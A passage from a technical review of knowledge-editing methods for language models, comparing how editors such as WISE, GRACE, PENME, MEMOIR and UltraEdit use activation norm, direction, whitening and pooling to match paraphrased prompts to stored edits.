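Vardhan and Teja also trained probes to identify a token's part of speech. The probe on the full vector was right 82.3% of the time, the probe on direction alone 81.6%, and the probe on norm alone 29.7%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Direction carries nearly all the accessible information about part of speech, even though rescaling did more harm to agreement. They therefore distinguish what a vector encodes from how the model uses it.

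Averaged over seven layers, their probes were 91.6% accurate with the full vector and 79.9% with direction alone, a much larger loss than the 0.04 points that Aparin and Gaintseva found on average for sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness. The norm might help when combined with direction. The gap might also come from how the probes were trained, since vectors of norm 1 in 1,024 dimensions have very small entries, and a probe that penalises large weights may fit them less well. At layers 8 and 12, within the range altered in the perturbation experiment, the norm alone gave 19.7% and 18.8% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

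To explain why norm should affect agreement, Vardhan and Teja compared norm with parse depth, a word's distance from the root of the sentence's grammatical tree. Deeper words had slightly longer vectors, with a correlation of 0.142. The correlation is statistically solid, but depth accounts for about 2% of the variation in norm. Rescaling the vectors reduced the correlation to 0.036, while rotating them reduced it only to 0.126, which they take as evidence that rescaling destroys structural information. But randomly changing the norm will weaken its correlation with anything, and rotation preserves the norm by design.

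Attention provides cleaner evidence that a model can use norms. An attention block scores how much one token attends to another by taking the dot product of a query and a key, which is the product of their norms and the cosine of the angle between them. (These keys are unrelated to the ones in an editor's codebook.) In *Large Language Models without QK-Normalization*, Tao, Qiao and colleagues (2026) shuffled the norms of the attention keys between texts in a model with 190 million parameters, keeping every direction and the overall set of norms the same. Loss rose by 0.188, so the model must have relied on particular tokens having particular norms.

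This design avoids a weakness of rescaling, which can produce vectors of a length the model never normally encounters. But the experiment does not show that models need this information. Tao and colleagues also trained models that normalise queries and keys, and these had lower validation loss than the standard version at 190 million parameters (4.10 compared with 4.19) and almost the same loss at 7 billion (2.90 compared with 2.89). Shuffling MLP activation norms between prompts in a similar way would show whether a model relies on them.

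To be useful to an editor, the norm would have to be similar across paraphrases of a fact and different for other facts. If norm tracks grammatical structure, as Vardhan and Teja propose, "The twin city of Pittsburgh is" and "Pittsburgh is a twin city of" should tend to have different norms, while "The twin city of Portsmouth is" should have almost the same norm as the first. That would be a reason to discard the norm when matching prompts. Their advice to editors is consistent with this, since they recommend preserving direction to protect factual knowledge and norm to protect grammar.

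### Longer vectors for more informative words

The idea that a vector's length, or norm, carries information is older than current language models. Earlier systems such as skip-gram gave each word one fixed vector, trained to predict which words appear near it. Researchers noticed that proper nouns tended to have longer vectors than function words. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) explains this difference in terms of information gain.

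They measured how informative a word w is by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(w), which compares the words that appear near w with the words in the corpus as a whole. Almost anything can appear near "the", so its divergence is only 0.04. For "stenella", a genus of dolphins, it is 10.24. In skip-gram, the probability of a neighbouring word depends exponentially on the inner product of its context vector with the vector u of the word w. A longer u therefore pushes the predicted neighbours further from the corpus average, much as a longer k changes a model's predictions more. For small departures from that average, the relation is

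2 KL(w) ≈ (u − ū)ᵀ G (u − ū)

where ū is the average word vector and G is the covariance matrix of the context vectors. The right side is a squared length, measured from the average word and weighted by G. Even the plain squared norm fitted well. In a corpus of 17 million words, it accounted for 83% of the variation in KL(w) among words that occurred more than 1,000 times.

Frequency complicates this result. Rare words have larger divergences, partly because they are more specific and partly because a few occurrences give a distorted sample of their neighbours. Oyama and colleagues estimated the distortion by shuffling the corpus, which preserves every word's frequency but makes its neighbours random, so any remaining divergence is error. For norms, they subtracted a low value typical of words with the same frequency. This made the norm much better at separating proper nouns from verbs, raising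 the area under the ROC curve from 0.656 to 0.842, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Frequency had obscured some of the information in the norm and also produced some spurious correlation.

The same theory applies to a language model's final hidden states, because these also pass through a softmax to give word probabilities. Oyama and colleagues found an approximately linear relation in RoBERTa and Llama 2, though it was looser than in skip-gram. MLP activations in the middle of a model do not feed a softmax, so the theory doesn't cover them. Even if it did, the norm would indicate how specific a word is, not which word it is. Pittsburgh and Portsmouth, both city names, could easily have similar norms.

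### Routing by the size of an activation difference

WISE, an editor that Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WISE*, makes practical use of the norm. It copies the down-projection W of one MLP block and trains the copy, W′, on the corrections. The original matrix remains as the main memory, and the copy serves as a side memory. For each prompt, WISE decides which matrix to use by computing how much the choice would matter:

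Δ(k) = ‖(W′ − W)k‖

The block uses W′ if Δ(k) exceeds a threshold, and W otherwise. The threshold is the smallest score WISE has recorded for any edited prompt.

Nothing guarantees that unrelated prompts will score low, so training includes a penalty that pushes them down. With Δₑ for the score of an edited prompt, Δᵤ for that of an unrelated one, and three constants a, b and c, the penalty is

max(0, Δᵤ − a) + max(0, b − Δₑ) + max(0, c − (Δₑ − Δᵤ))

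The penalty is zero when unrelated prompts score below a, edited prompts score above b, and the gap between their scores is at least c. Without it, locality after 1,000 edits fell from 1.00 to 0.72.

The score combines norm and direction. If u is the unit vector in the direction of k, then Δ(k) = ‖k‖ × ‖(W′ − W)u‖, so a prompt can pass the threshold because its activation is long or because it points in a direction that the edits changed a lot. For example, if the threshold is 10, an edited prompt with norm 5 and a directional factor of 2.4 passes with a score of 12. A paraphrase with the same direction but norm 4 would score 9.6 and get the old answer. An unrelated prompt with a factor of 1.1 and norm 10 would score 11 and get the side memory. Unlike GRACE's radius, this rule never rejects a prompt because its activation is too long.

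In the original tests on LLaMA-2-7B, WISE scored 0.77 for reliability, 0.72 for generalisation and 1.00 for locality after 1,000 edits from zsRE. GRACE scored 0.93, 0.08 and 1.00. Fang and colleagues later compared both editors with their own direction-based editor on newer models and longer sequences of edits. Each cell gives reliability, generalisation and locality on zsRE.

| Model and editor | 100 edits | 1,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
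| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, WISE | 0.90 / 0.87 / 1.00 | 0.63 / 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.21 / 0.20 / 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRACE | 1.00 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.03 / 1.00 |
| SEA-LION-32B, WISE | 0.94 / 0.72 / 1.00 | 0.70 / 0.63 / 1.00 | 0.57 / 0.54 / 1.00 |
| SEA-LION-32B, GRACE | 0.46 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.02 / 1.00 |

WISE gets steadily worse as edits accumulate, but its reliability and generalisation fall together. It does almost as well on paraphrases as on the edited prompts, whereas GRACE almost never recognises a paraphrase. A matching rule that depends on norm can therefore generalise, at least when it also includes a trained matrix. Fang and colleagues attribute WISE's decline to drift in the side memory, which holds more and more edits in one matrix. An experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that storage and routing both contribute.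 With several side memories and 3,000 edits, the average of the three measures was 0.73. It rose to 0.82 when they always selected the correct memory by hand, but reliability was still only 0.75.

Other recent comparisons are mixed. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) tests WISE on CounterFact, whose unrelated prompts resemble the edits more closely. After 10,000 edits, WISE succeeded on 97.2%, 80.0% and 68.9% of edits in three models. Its locality score on LLaMA3 was 15.8, compared with 21.6 for GRACE. In *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026), WISE scored well below AlphaEdit, an editor that changes the model's own weights. Later work still uses the routing score, however. *REPAIR* (2025) applies the same formula to choose among several side memories and adds a step that removes edits with high error rates.

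None of these results isolates the norm's contribution. The penalty trains W′ to respond strongly to the directions of edited prompts and weakly to those of unrelated ones, which could account for most of the separation. Dividing Δ(k) by ‖k‖ and retraining with the penalty on the new score would show how much WISE gains or loses by letting longer activations count for more.

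## The case that neither plain cosine nor norm is the right measure

Dividing activations by their norms removes only the error caused by differences in norm. Suppose each activation is the sum of a wording part of length 4 and a fact part of length 3, and that the parts for different wordings and different facts are all at right angles to one another. Every activation then has norm 5. Two prompts about the same fact in different words have a cosine similarity of 9/25 = 0.36, while two prompts about different facts in the same words have a cosine similarity of 16/25 = 0.64. The prompts about different facts are also closer in Euclidean distance, and normalising doesn't change this because all the norms are already equal.

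### How often an unrelated prompt is nearer

Rizwan and colleagues call this problem lexical bias and measured how often it occurs. From each of 500 CounterFact entries, they took an edit prompt, a paraphrase, and an unrelated prompt that shared many words with the edit. They ran all three through a model and took the MLP block's output at each layer, averaging over tokens in models without a dedicated sentence token. They then counted how often the unrelated prompt was nearer to the edit than the paraphrase was. The count was lowest in the early layers, apart from the first, rose in the middle of the model, and fell slightly towards the end. They suggest that attention gradually mixes information from different tokens, so the vector comes to reflect the wording of the whole prompt.

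At layer 2, the layer chosen for editing, the unrelated prompt was nearer to the edit than the paraphrase was in 46% of cases in T5-small, 10% in GPT2-XL and 11% in Llama-2-7B. Both kinds of prompt shared about as many words with the edit, with a mean ROUGE-1 score (word overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.31 for paraphrases and 0.29 for unrelated prompts. A measure that only counted shared words would therefore choose wrongly about half the time, which is roughly what happened in T5-small. The two larger models did much better, but they could have done so without capturing meaning. A paraphrase usually repeats the subject's name, while the unrelated prompt repeats the sentence around it, so an early layer could rank them correctly just because "Pittsburgh" and "Portsmouth" have different vectors.

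These percentages come from Euclidean distances between MLP outputs, so differences in norm may have caused some of the errors. Repeating the count with the cosine similarity of MLP activations, which ignores norm, would show how much of the bias remains.

### Learning a better space

Rizwan and colleagues' editor, PENME, passes the MLP output through a small two-layer network before comparing it with stored keys. They train this network on pairs of prompts. If x is the projected edit prompt and z the other projected prompt, the loss for a paraphrase is

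½‖x − z‖²

and the loss for an unrelated prompt, or for a different edit, is

½ max(0, m − ‖x − z‖)²

The first term pulls paraphrases towards the edit. The second pushes other prompts away until they are at least a distance m from it. PENME stores one key per edit, with a radius equal to the distance of the farthest training paraphrase plus a small margin.

The table shows the share of held-out cases in which the unrelated prompt was nearer, before and after projection. It also shows generalisation and locality after 2,000 CounterFact edits.

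| Model | Nearer before | Nearer after | PENME | GRACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-small | 46% | 6.4% | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.14 / 0.86 |
| GPT2-XL | 10% | 2.8% | 0.88 / 0.85 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 11% | 0% | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.00 / 1.00 |

PENME recognises most paraphrases that GRACE misses, but with somewhat lower locality. Rizwan and colleagues count a paraphrase as a success when it falls within the radius of the right key, which is easier than generating the right answer. In Llama-2-7B, the projection ranked every held-out paraphrase ahead of its unrelated prompt, yet 13% of unrelated prompts still triggered an edit, because a prompt can fall within the radius of any of the 2,000 keys and some radii are large. Some bias towards shared wording also remained in Llama-2-7B. Paraphrases that matched the right edit had a ROUGE-1 overlap with it of about 0.63, compared with about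 0.50 for those that failed.

The projection also depends on its training data. For the results in the table, Rizwan and colleagues trained it on the edits themselves, with unrelated prompts and paraphrases for each edit, including three paraphrases written by ChatGPT. When they trained it on 2,000 other CounterFact entries and then froze it, generalisation on new CounterFact edits in Llama-2-7B fell to 0.82 and locality stayed at 0.87. On zsRE, the frozen projection scored 0.79 for generalisation and 0.72 for locality, compared with 0.97 and 0.99 for one trained on the zsRE edits. The drop in locality is striking because unrelated zsRE prompts share so few words with the edits. The network had partly learned which differences matter in CounterFact rather than in general.

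### Why cosine depends on the coordinates

Simple statistics might provide some of the same benefit without training, because they can correct two weaknesses of cosine. Cosine measures the angle between two vectors from the origin, so a large mean shared by all activations pushes every cosine towards 1, as the common vector described earlier does. A few large coordinates can have the same effect. Suppose every activation has 80 in the same coordinate and either 1 or -1, at random, in the other 999. Each activation then has a squared norm of 7,399, and the large coordinate alone contributes 6,400 to the inner product of any two, so even unrelated prompts have a cosine of about 0.86. Researchers call such an uneven spread of directions anisotropy.

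Subtracting the mean, or centring, can reverse which vector is nearest. Suppose activations in ordinary text have a mean of (10, 0, 0), and take

- a stored key, (10, 2, 0)
- a paraphrase, (10, 6, 0)
- an unrelated prompt, (10, 0, 1)

The cosine with the key is 112/(√104 × √136) = 0.94 for the paraphrase and 100/(√104 × √101) = 0.98 for the unrelated prompt, so the unrelated prompt is nearer. After centring, the key is (0, 2, 0), the paraphrase is (0, 6, 0) and the unrelated prompt is (0, 0, 1). The cosine with the key is then 1 for the paraphrase and 0 for the unrelated prompt.

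Cosine and norm also depend on the scale of each coordinate, which is partly arbitrary in an MLP activation. In a gated block, multiplying a row of W_up by 10 and dividing the matching column of W_down by 10 makes one entry of the activation ten times as large but leaves the block's output unchanged for every input. Two models that compute the same function can therefore rank the same two prompts differently, whether by cosine with a key or by norm. Training does not set these scales at random, so cosine may still work well in practice.

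### The inner product in ROME's update

ROME's formula for changing the down-projection contains a measure of similarity that does not have this problem. Let k be the activation of the edited prompt and r the change that the editor wants in the block's output. ROME looks for a change Δ to the matrix that satisfies Δk = r and disturbs ordinary activations x as little as possible. The average squared disturbance is

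E‖Δx‖² = tr(ΔCΔᵀ), where C = E[xxᵀ]

The matrix C is the second moment of the activations. Minimising the disturbance subject to Δk = r requires ΔC = λkᵀ for some vector λ, and hence Δ = λkᵀC⁻¹. The constraint then gives λ = r/(kᵀC⁻¹k). For a new activation q, the block's output changes by

Δq = r × (kᵀC⁻¹q) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The edit at k therefore affects q in proportion to kᵀC⁻¹q. Multiplying both vectors by C^(−1/2), which is called whitening, shrinks the directions in which ordinary activations are large and stretches the others. The edit's effect on q is then the inner product of the whitened vectors, divided by the squared norm of the whitened key. This is not a cosine, because it is not divided by the norm of q.

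In the three-dimensional example, suppose activations vary around their mean with variance 1 in each coordinate and no correlations. C is then diagonal, with entries 101, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Paraphrase | Unrelated prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cosine | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Centred cosine | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| ROME's response | 2.60 | 0.20 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.96 | 0.31 |

ROME's response ranks the two prompts correctly, but the paraphrase receives 2.6 times the intended change because its activation has a large norm. The unrelated prompt still receives a fifth of the intended change, because C includes the mean, so whitening with it shrinks the shared component without removing it. Dividing by both whitened norms, as in the last row, removes the overshoot.

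The whitened inner product also doesn't depend on the arbitrary scales. If an invertible matrix A turns every activation x into Ax, then C becomes ACAᵀ, and A cancels from kᵀC⁻¹q. The drawback is that C is hard to estimate because it is so large. Llama 3 8B has MLP activations with 14,336 entries, so C has about 103 million distinct values. ROME's formula was also designed to disturb ordinary text as little as possible, not to recognise paraphrases. Whitening gives more weight to whatever is rare in ordinary text, which includes unusual wording as well as unusual facts.

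### The same fact in another language

A translation is an extreme paraphrase because it keeps the fact but changes nearly all the words. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) used ROME's response to measure how much of an edit made in English reaches the same prompt in German, Hindi, Urdu or Chinese. A response of 1 would mean the translation receives the whole change.

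In Llama-3.1-8B, the response for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12, while for Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 at every layer. This difference fits the idea that activations follow wording, because German shares an alphabet and the spelling of many names with English. The broader similarity between German and English could also explain it, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

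Verma and colleagues then trained the model to bring translations together. At layers 16 to 25, their training objective raised the cosine similarity between the MLP states of matching facts relative to other facts. The table shows the results of ROME edits at layer 20 before and after this training. Efficacy is the percentage of cases in which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

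| Language | Response before | Response after | Efficacy before | Efficacy after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German | 0.212 | 0.858 | 72.6 | 61.2 |
| Hindi | 0.025 | 0.618 | 49.6 | 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.015 | 0.517 | 46.7 | 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.086 | 0.579 | 33.6 | 39.5 |

The keys became far more similar, but efficacy clearly rose only for Urdu and Chinese, and fell by 11 points for German. The training also lowered accuracy on XNLI, a test of reasoning in several languages, by 4 to 8 points.

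To explain this, Verma and colleagues compare the change that the English edit delivers with the change that an edit in the target language would have made. Call the English change r₁ and the target-language change r₂. One can split r₂ into a part γr₁ along the English change and a remainder r₂⊥ at right angles to it. If the response is α, the relative squared error is

(γ − α)² + ‖r₂⊥‖² / ‖r₁‖²

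Better matching alters α and so affects only the first term. The remainder was about 0.9 times as long as r₁ in all four languages, and training barely changed it. For German, α rose well past γ, which was about 0.49, so the edit overshot even along the direction the two changes shared.

A codebook editor could face the same difficulty, because the stored change might not produce the Urdu answer even if an Urdu prompt matched an English key perfectly. But the error formula is only a rough guide to behaviour. Its correlation with the loss in editing success was between 0.10 and 0.22 across layers 12 to 24. ROME was also a weak editor at layer 20, where its efficacy was only 50.8% even on the English prompts.

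### Comparing which units are most active

Another way to limit the influence of large coordinates is to ignore how large they are. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, a different group from the one behind WISE, compare prompts by which entries of the MLP activation are largest. Their editor keeps the original down-projection and adds a second matrix of the same shape, initially all zeros, to store the edits. For each edited prompt it does the following:

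1. It averages the activation over all tokens in the prompt and subtracts the mean activation of 100 unrelated prompts.
2. It marks the largest entries with 1 and the rest with 0. In Llama 3 8B, it marks 4,096 of the 14,336 entries.
3. It shuffles the positions of the marks, using the same random permutation for every prompt. The result is the prompt's mask, and the whole procedure is called TopHash.
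4. It trains only the columns of the second matrix that the mask selects, and saves the mask.

When a new prompt arrives, the editor computes its mask and finds the saved mask with the most marks in common. The overlap ratio is the number of shared marks divided by 4,096. If the ratio is at least 0.4, the editor adds the contribution of the columns selected by the saved mask. Otherwise, it uses only the original matrix. The permutation is meant to spread edits away from the units that are most often active, and it doesn't change the overlap because it moves every prompt's marks in the same way.

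Doubling an activation doesn't change the order of its entries, so the mask stays the same and the comparison doesn't depend on the norm. Unlike cosine, the comparison also gives equal weight to an entry of 80 and an entry of 2 if both are among the largest, and no single unit can contribute more than 1/4,096 to the overlap ratio.

With centring, the mask is no longer strictly independent of the norm. Suppose the activation is (10, 3, 0) and the mean is (9, 1, 0). The difference is (1, 2, 0), whose largest entry is the second. Doubling the activation gives a difference of (11, 5, 0), whose largest entry is the first. Centring had little effect in practice. After 1,000 zsRE edits in Llama 3, omitting it lowered reliability from 0.94 to 0.92 and left generalisation at 0.85 and locality at 1.00.

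That result is some evidence against the importance of centring, but centring matters less for masks than for cosine, because a unit that is always active adds only one shared mark to every comparison, however large its entry. The threshold can allow for these marks, as it must already allow for chance. Two random masks in Llama 3 would have an expected overlap of 4,096/14,336, or 0.29, so a threshold of 0.4 is only 0.11 above chance.

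Wang and colleagues compared MEMOIR with GRACE and WISE on zsRE. For GRACE, they tried radii of 1, 3 and 10 and reported the best result. Each cell lists reliability, generalisation and locality for Llama 3.

| Editor | 1,000 edits | 7,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MEMOIR | 0.94 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.85 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.98 |
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.31 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
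| WISE | 0.66 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.59 / 0.57 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |

Two further tests help show what the masks contribute. When the editor used each new prompt's own mask instead of searching for a saved one, generalisation after 1,000 edits fell from 0.85 to 0.77 and locality from 1.00 to 0.68. When Wang and colleagues assigned each distinct input its own random mask, reliability was 0.95 but generalisation was only 0.31. Paraphrases therefore tend to activate many of the same units, and MEMOIR relies on this overlap to recognise them.

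The zsRE results show less clearly how well the masks distinguish similar prompts. In one example, the paraphrase of "What network aired Faszination Wissen?" only replaces "What network" with "Which station", while the unrelated prompt is about the cartoon Dragon Ball Super and shares no words with the edit.

Wang and colleagues also used RippleEdits, a dataset that includes questions about other properties of the edited subject. After 100 edits, MEMOIR scored 0.59 on these questions, the highest of any editor they tested. GRACE scored 0.10 despite near-perfect locality on zsRE, so it is hard to tell how much of a low score comes from edits changing other answers and how much from questions the model could not answer anyway.

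### Normalising each feature during editing

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, report a large benefit from centring and rescaling, which might seem to settle the matter in favour of correcting the coordinates. UltraEdit changes the model's own weights and has no codebook. For each edit, it takes the activation that enters the edited matrix and the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output, which indicates how the output should change. It joins the two into one vector z and standardises every entry:

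ẑ = (z − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each entry over all edits so far, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. UltraEdit updates μ and σ with each new batch. This form of whitening takes little compute. It equalises the scale of the entries but ignores correlations between them.

Gu and colleagues tested the effect on 20,000 zsRE edits and averaged the results across GPT-J, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They measured specificity as accuracy on unrelated questions. The last row gives the average for the same three models before editing, calculated from figures in *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

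| Version | Edited prompts | Paraphrases | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full UltraEdit | 84.5 | 80.2 | 41.3 |
| Without normalisation | 36.2 | 35.3 | 38.1 |
| Statistics never updated | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Before editing | 36.1 | 35.3 | 38.1 |

Without normalisation, accuracy is almost exactly what it was before editing because the edits had almost no effect, not because they interfered with one another or matched the wrong prompts. Ma and colleagues likewise found that the weight updates became too small when they removed the normalisation. They measured a gradient variance of at most about 0.0001 in any direction, so standardising the gradients enlarges them at least a hundredfold. Part of the benefit is therefore a larger step size, and a fair comparison would retune the learning rate for the version without normalisation. Never updating the statistics did far more harm, because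 the model could no longer answer even questions it had answered correctly before.

The formula for the update also shows that the normalised activations play almost no role in matching. In the version that Ma and colleagues analyse, if edit i has activation kᵢ, its contribution to the output for a new activation q is proportional to

‖k̃ᵢ‖² × kᵢᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹q

where k̃ᵢ is the standardised activation, S is the sum of kⱼkⱼᵀ over the current batch and λ is a constant. The standardised activation only sets the strength of the edit. The comparison with q uses the original activations in an inner product much like ROME's, with the current batch in place of ordinary text. If the batch contains a single edit, it reduces to a plain inner product divided by ‖kᵢ‖² + λ. (Gu and colleagues describe the activations in this formula as unnormalised, although their theoretical argument treats them as normalised.)

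Ma and colleagues explain the benefit through the gradients. Gradients from different edits have a common component, and repeatedly writing it into the weights would keep moving the model in one direction. Subtracting the running mean removes this component and leaves what is specific to each edit. They assume, among other things, that the gradient distribution changes more and more slowly. Under these assumptions, the updates stay bounded in size and those for unrelated edits become nearly perpendicular. Better estimates of the mean and variance also explain why, surprisingly, edits succeeded more often when others had come before them.

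Their own editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up phase and replaces the entry-by-entry scaling of the gradients with full whitening. On 20,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, a dataset of changes to Wikidata, it reached 78.9% accuracy in Mistral 7B, compared with 75.1% without full whitening. So correlations between coordinates matter for deciding what to write, but these results do not show whether they matter for deciding which prompt matches a key.

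### The reply from the directional view

Fang and colleagues can reply that one fixed method, based on the activation's direction, works across seven models without a learned metric. This is a serious practical advantage, because PENME needs paraphrases and unrelated prompts to train its projection, and full whitening requires a large matrix for each edited layer. PENME's frozen projection also did much worse on a new dataset. MEMOIR needs neither a trained projection nor a whitening matrix, but its threshold still ranges from 0.4 to 0.46 across four models. Centring helps MEMOIR only slightly, which suggests that a shared mean need not ruin a comparison of activations.

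Fang and colleagues' method works across many models, so it does not depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. But it may still fail to overcome lexical bias, which depends on the prompts as well as the model and which zsRE barely tests. On one measure of word overlap that Rizwan and colleagues report, unrelated prompts in zsRE score 0.09 and paraphrases 0.40. In CounterFact, unrelated prompts score 0.43, slightly higher than paraphrases at 0.40.

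## What sets the norm: prompt length, wording and upstream normalisation

Fang and colleagues describe the norm of an MLP activation as a gain that differs from prompt to prompt, driven by the prompt's surface form, its length, and the normalisation upstream of the block. Their evidence is indirect. Matching improved when they removed the norm from the comparison, but they did not measure how the norm changes with any of the three factors. We can work out much of the effect of normalisation algebraically, and use a simple model to predict how length should affect an averaged activation. The effects of wording and position have to be measured, and most existing measurements come from the residual stream.

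### The MLP block does not receive the stream's norm

If d is the width of the residual stream, RMSNorm without its learned gain is

RMSNorm(h) = √d × h / ‖h‖

Multiplying h by a positive number c also multiplies ‖h‖ by c, so c cancels when h is divided by ‖h‖. The MLP block therefore gets the same input x from h and from ch, and computes the same activation k. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and then rescales the result to length √d, so c cancels there too. The online post *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* makes this argument for GPT-2. A reader's comment below the post points out that c cancels only when it multiplies the whole vector. Lengthening one component of the stream, such as an earlier block's contribution, changes the direction of the sum and so changes k.

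The cancellation is slightly incomplete because implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports that the smallest vectors reaching the normalisation step before the MLP in Qwen2.5-0.5B have a root-mean-square entry of 0.012 in the first block and at least 0.14 in all later ones. If the constant is one millionth, doubling the smallest vector lengthens the normalised output by about 0.3% in the first block and by less than 0.01% in later blocks.

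Normalisation therefore removes differences in scale before they reach k. Because the blocks read only the normalised stream and cosine ignores norm, larger residual-stream norms cannot by themselves require a higher matching threshold. This undercuts Fang and colleagues' suggestion that their threshold of 0.80 for GPT-OSS-20B fits the model's larger norms.

Normalisation can still affect the norm of k through its learned gain, which multiplies each entry of the normalised vector by a fixed factor. The factors are the same for every prompt but differ between entries, so the length of x depends on the direction of h. For example, in a stream with two entries and gains of 3 and 1, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1.41 after normalisation, but 4.24 and 1.41 after the gain. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found an extreme case in Qwen3-4B.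 Before layer 7, the normalisation step ahead of the MLP amplified the first token about as much as the others. At layer 7 it amplified the first token far more, because that token's output was concentrated in the entries with the largest gains.

In the older GRACE experiments on GPT2-XL, the stored key was the normalised residual stream. Its norm could vary only because of LayerNorm's learned parameters, so dividing the key by its norm would probably have changed little.

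### Norm and direction change together

Apart from the gain, the normalised stream x has a fixed length, so the norm of the activation k can differ between two prompts only if the direction of x differs. For example, in a ReLU block with two units that each read one entry of x, the inputs (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) all have norm 1.41, but their activations are (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), with norms of 1.41, 1 and 0. Changing the input from (1, 1) to (1, −1) shortens the activation and also turns it by 45 degrees.

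In a ReLU block without bias terms, the direction of k can even determine its norm. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ gave activations with the same direction but different norms, so that k₂ = ck₁. The same units would be active for both inputs, and on those units

W_A x₂ = c W_A x₁

where W_A contains the active units' rows of W_up. If d of these rows are linearly independent, it follows that x₂ = cx₁. But the two inputs had the same length before the gain, so c must be 1. In a block four times as wide as the stream, this requires at least a quarter of the units to be active, which is within the range of 10% to 50% that Geva and colleagues found for typical inputs.

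When the condition holds, two prompts cannot produce single-token activations that differ only in norm, so the norm is not a separate gain applied on top of the direction. A small change in direction might still come with a large change in norm, so the norm could vary a good deal among activations whose directions are nearly identical by cosine similarity.

The type of block would matter more without normalisation. For a ReLU block without biases, doubling the input doubles every active entry, so k becomes twice as long and keeps its direction. An entry of a SwiGLU activation is g × σ(g) × u, where g comes from W_gate, u from W_up, and σ is the sigmoid. Doubling the input multiplies this entry by 4σ(2g)/σ(g). This factor is close to 4 when g is large and positive, and close to 0 when g is strongly negative, so entries scale by different factors, which can change k's direction. The table shows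 two units with gate values of 2 and −1. Both have an up value of 1 in the SwiGLU block, and the ReLU block receives 2 and −1 directly.

| Block | Activation | With doubled input | Growth in norm | Change in angle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 2.0 times | 0° |
| SwiGLU | (1.76, −0.27) | (7.86, −0.48) | 4.4 times | 5° |

Dividing k by its norm would therefore undo the effect of rescaling the input in the ReLU block but not in the SwiGLU block. The models that researchers edit normalise the stream before the MLP, so changes in its scale don't reach either kind of block. The product in a gated block still makes k very sensitive to the direction of x.

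Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, show how strong this can be in Llama 2 7B. In a few blocks, some units have nearly parallel rows in W_gate and W_up. For certain tokens the gate also behaves almost linearly, so an entry of k is roughly the product of two similar projections of x. The block's output in the affected coordinates is then approximately

λ(s·x)² = λd cos²(s, x)

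where s is a unit vector and λ is a large constant. If the cosine between x and s rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the output grows 64-fold although x is no longer than before. Sun and colleagues call such a block a "directional quadratic amplifier".

### What averaging does to long and short prompts

Length has its most direct effect when an editor pools the activations of several tokens, meaning that it averages them into one vector. Fang and colleagues average over the last 60% of the prompt, so a prompt of 20 tokens contributes 12 activations and one of 10 tokens contributes 6. A simple model, which is not fitted to any data, shows what to expect. Suppose the activation at token i is

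kᵢ = μ + eᵢ

where μ is a part of norm m that all the tokens share, and eᵢ is an independent deviation with mean zero and typical norm s. The average of n activations is μ plus the average deviation. Independent deviations partly cancel, which reduces their expected squared norm from s² to s²/n. The cross term between μ and the average deviation is zero in expectation, so the norm of the average is about

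√(m² + s²/n)

Now take two prompts with the same μ, the same number of tokens and independent deviations. The expected inner product of their averages is m², and their cosine similarity is about

m² / (m² + s²/n)

With m = 6 and s = 8, a single token's activation has norm 10. Suppose 27 of the 36 units of m² come from a part that all prompts share, and the other 9 from the fact. The inner product for two prompts about different facts is then 27.

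| Tokens averaged | Norm | Cosine, same fact | Cosine, different facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 7.21 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 6.32 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 6.08 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The norm falls with prompt length, as Fang and colleagues say, but the cosine changes more, so unit-normalising leaves most of the effect of length in place. A fixed cosine threshold of 0.70 would reject the four-token paraphrase and accept the 64-token prompt about a different fact. Under Fang and colleagues' pooling rule, the model predicts that the norms of 10-token and 20-token prompts differ by 6%, while the cosine between paraphrases rises from 0.77 to 0.87. When two paraphrases differ in length, their cosine falls between the values for the two lengths. For example, averages of 4 and 64 tokens with the same μ have a cosine of 0.82.

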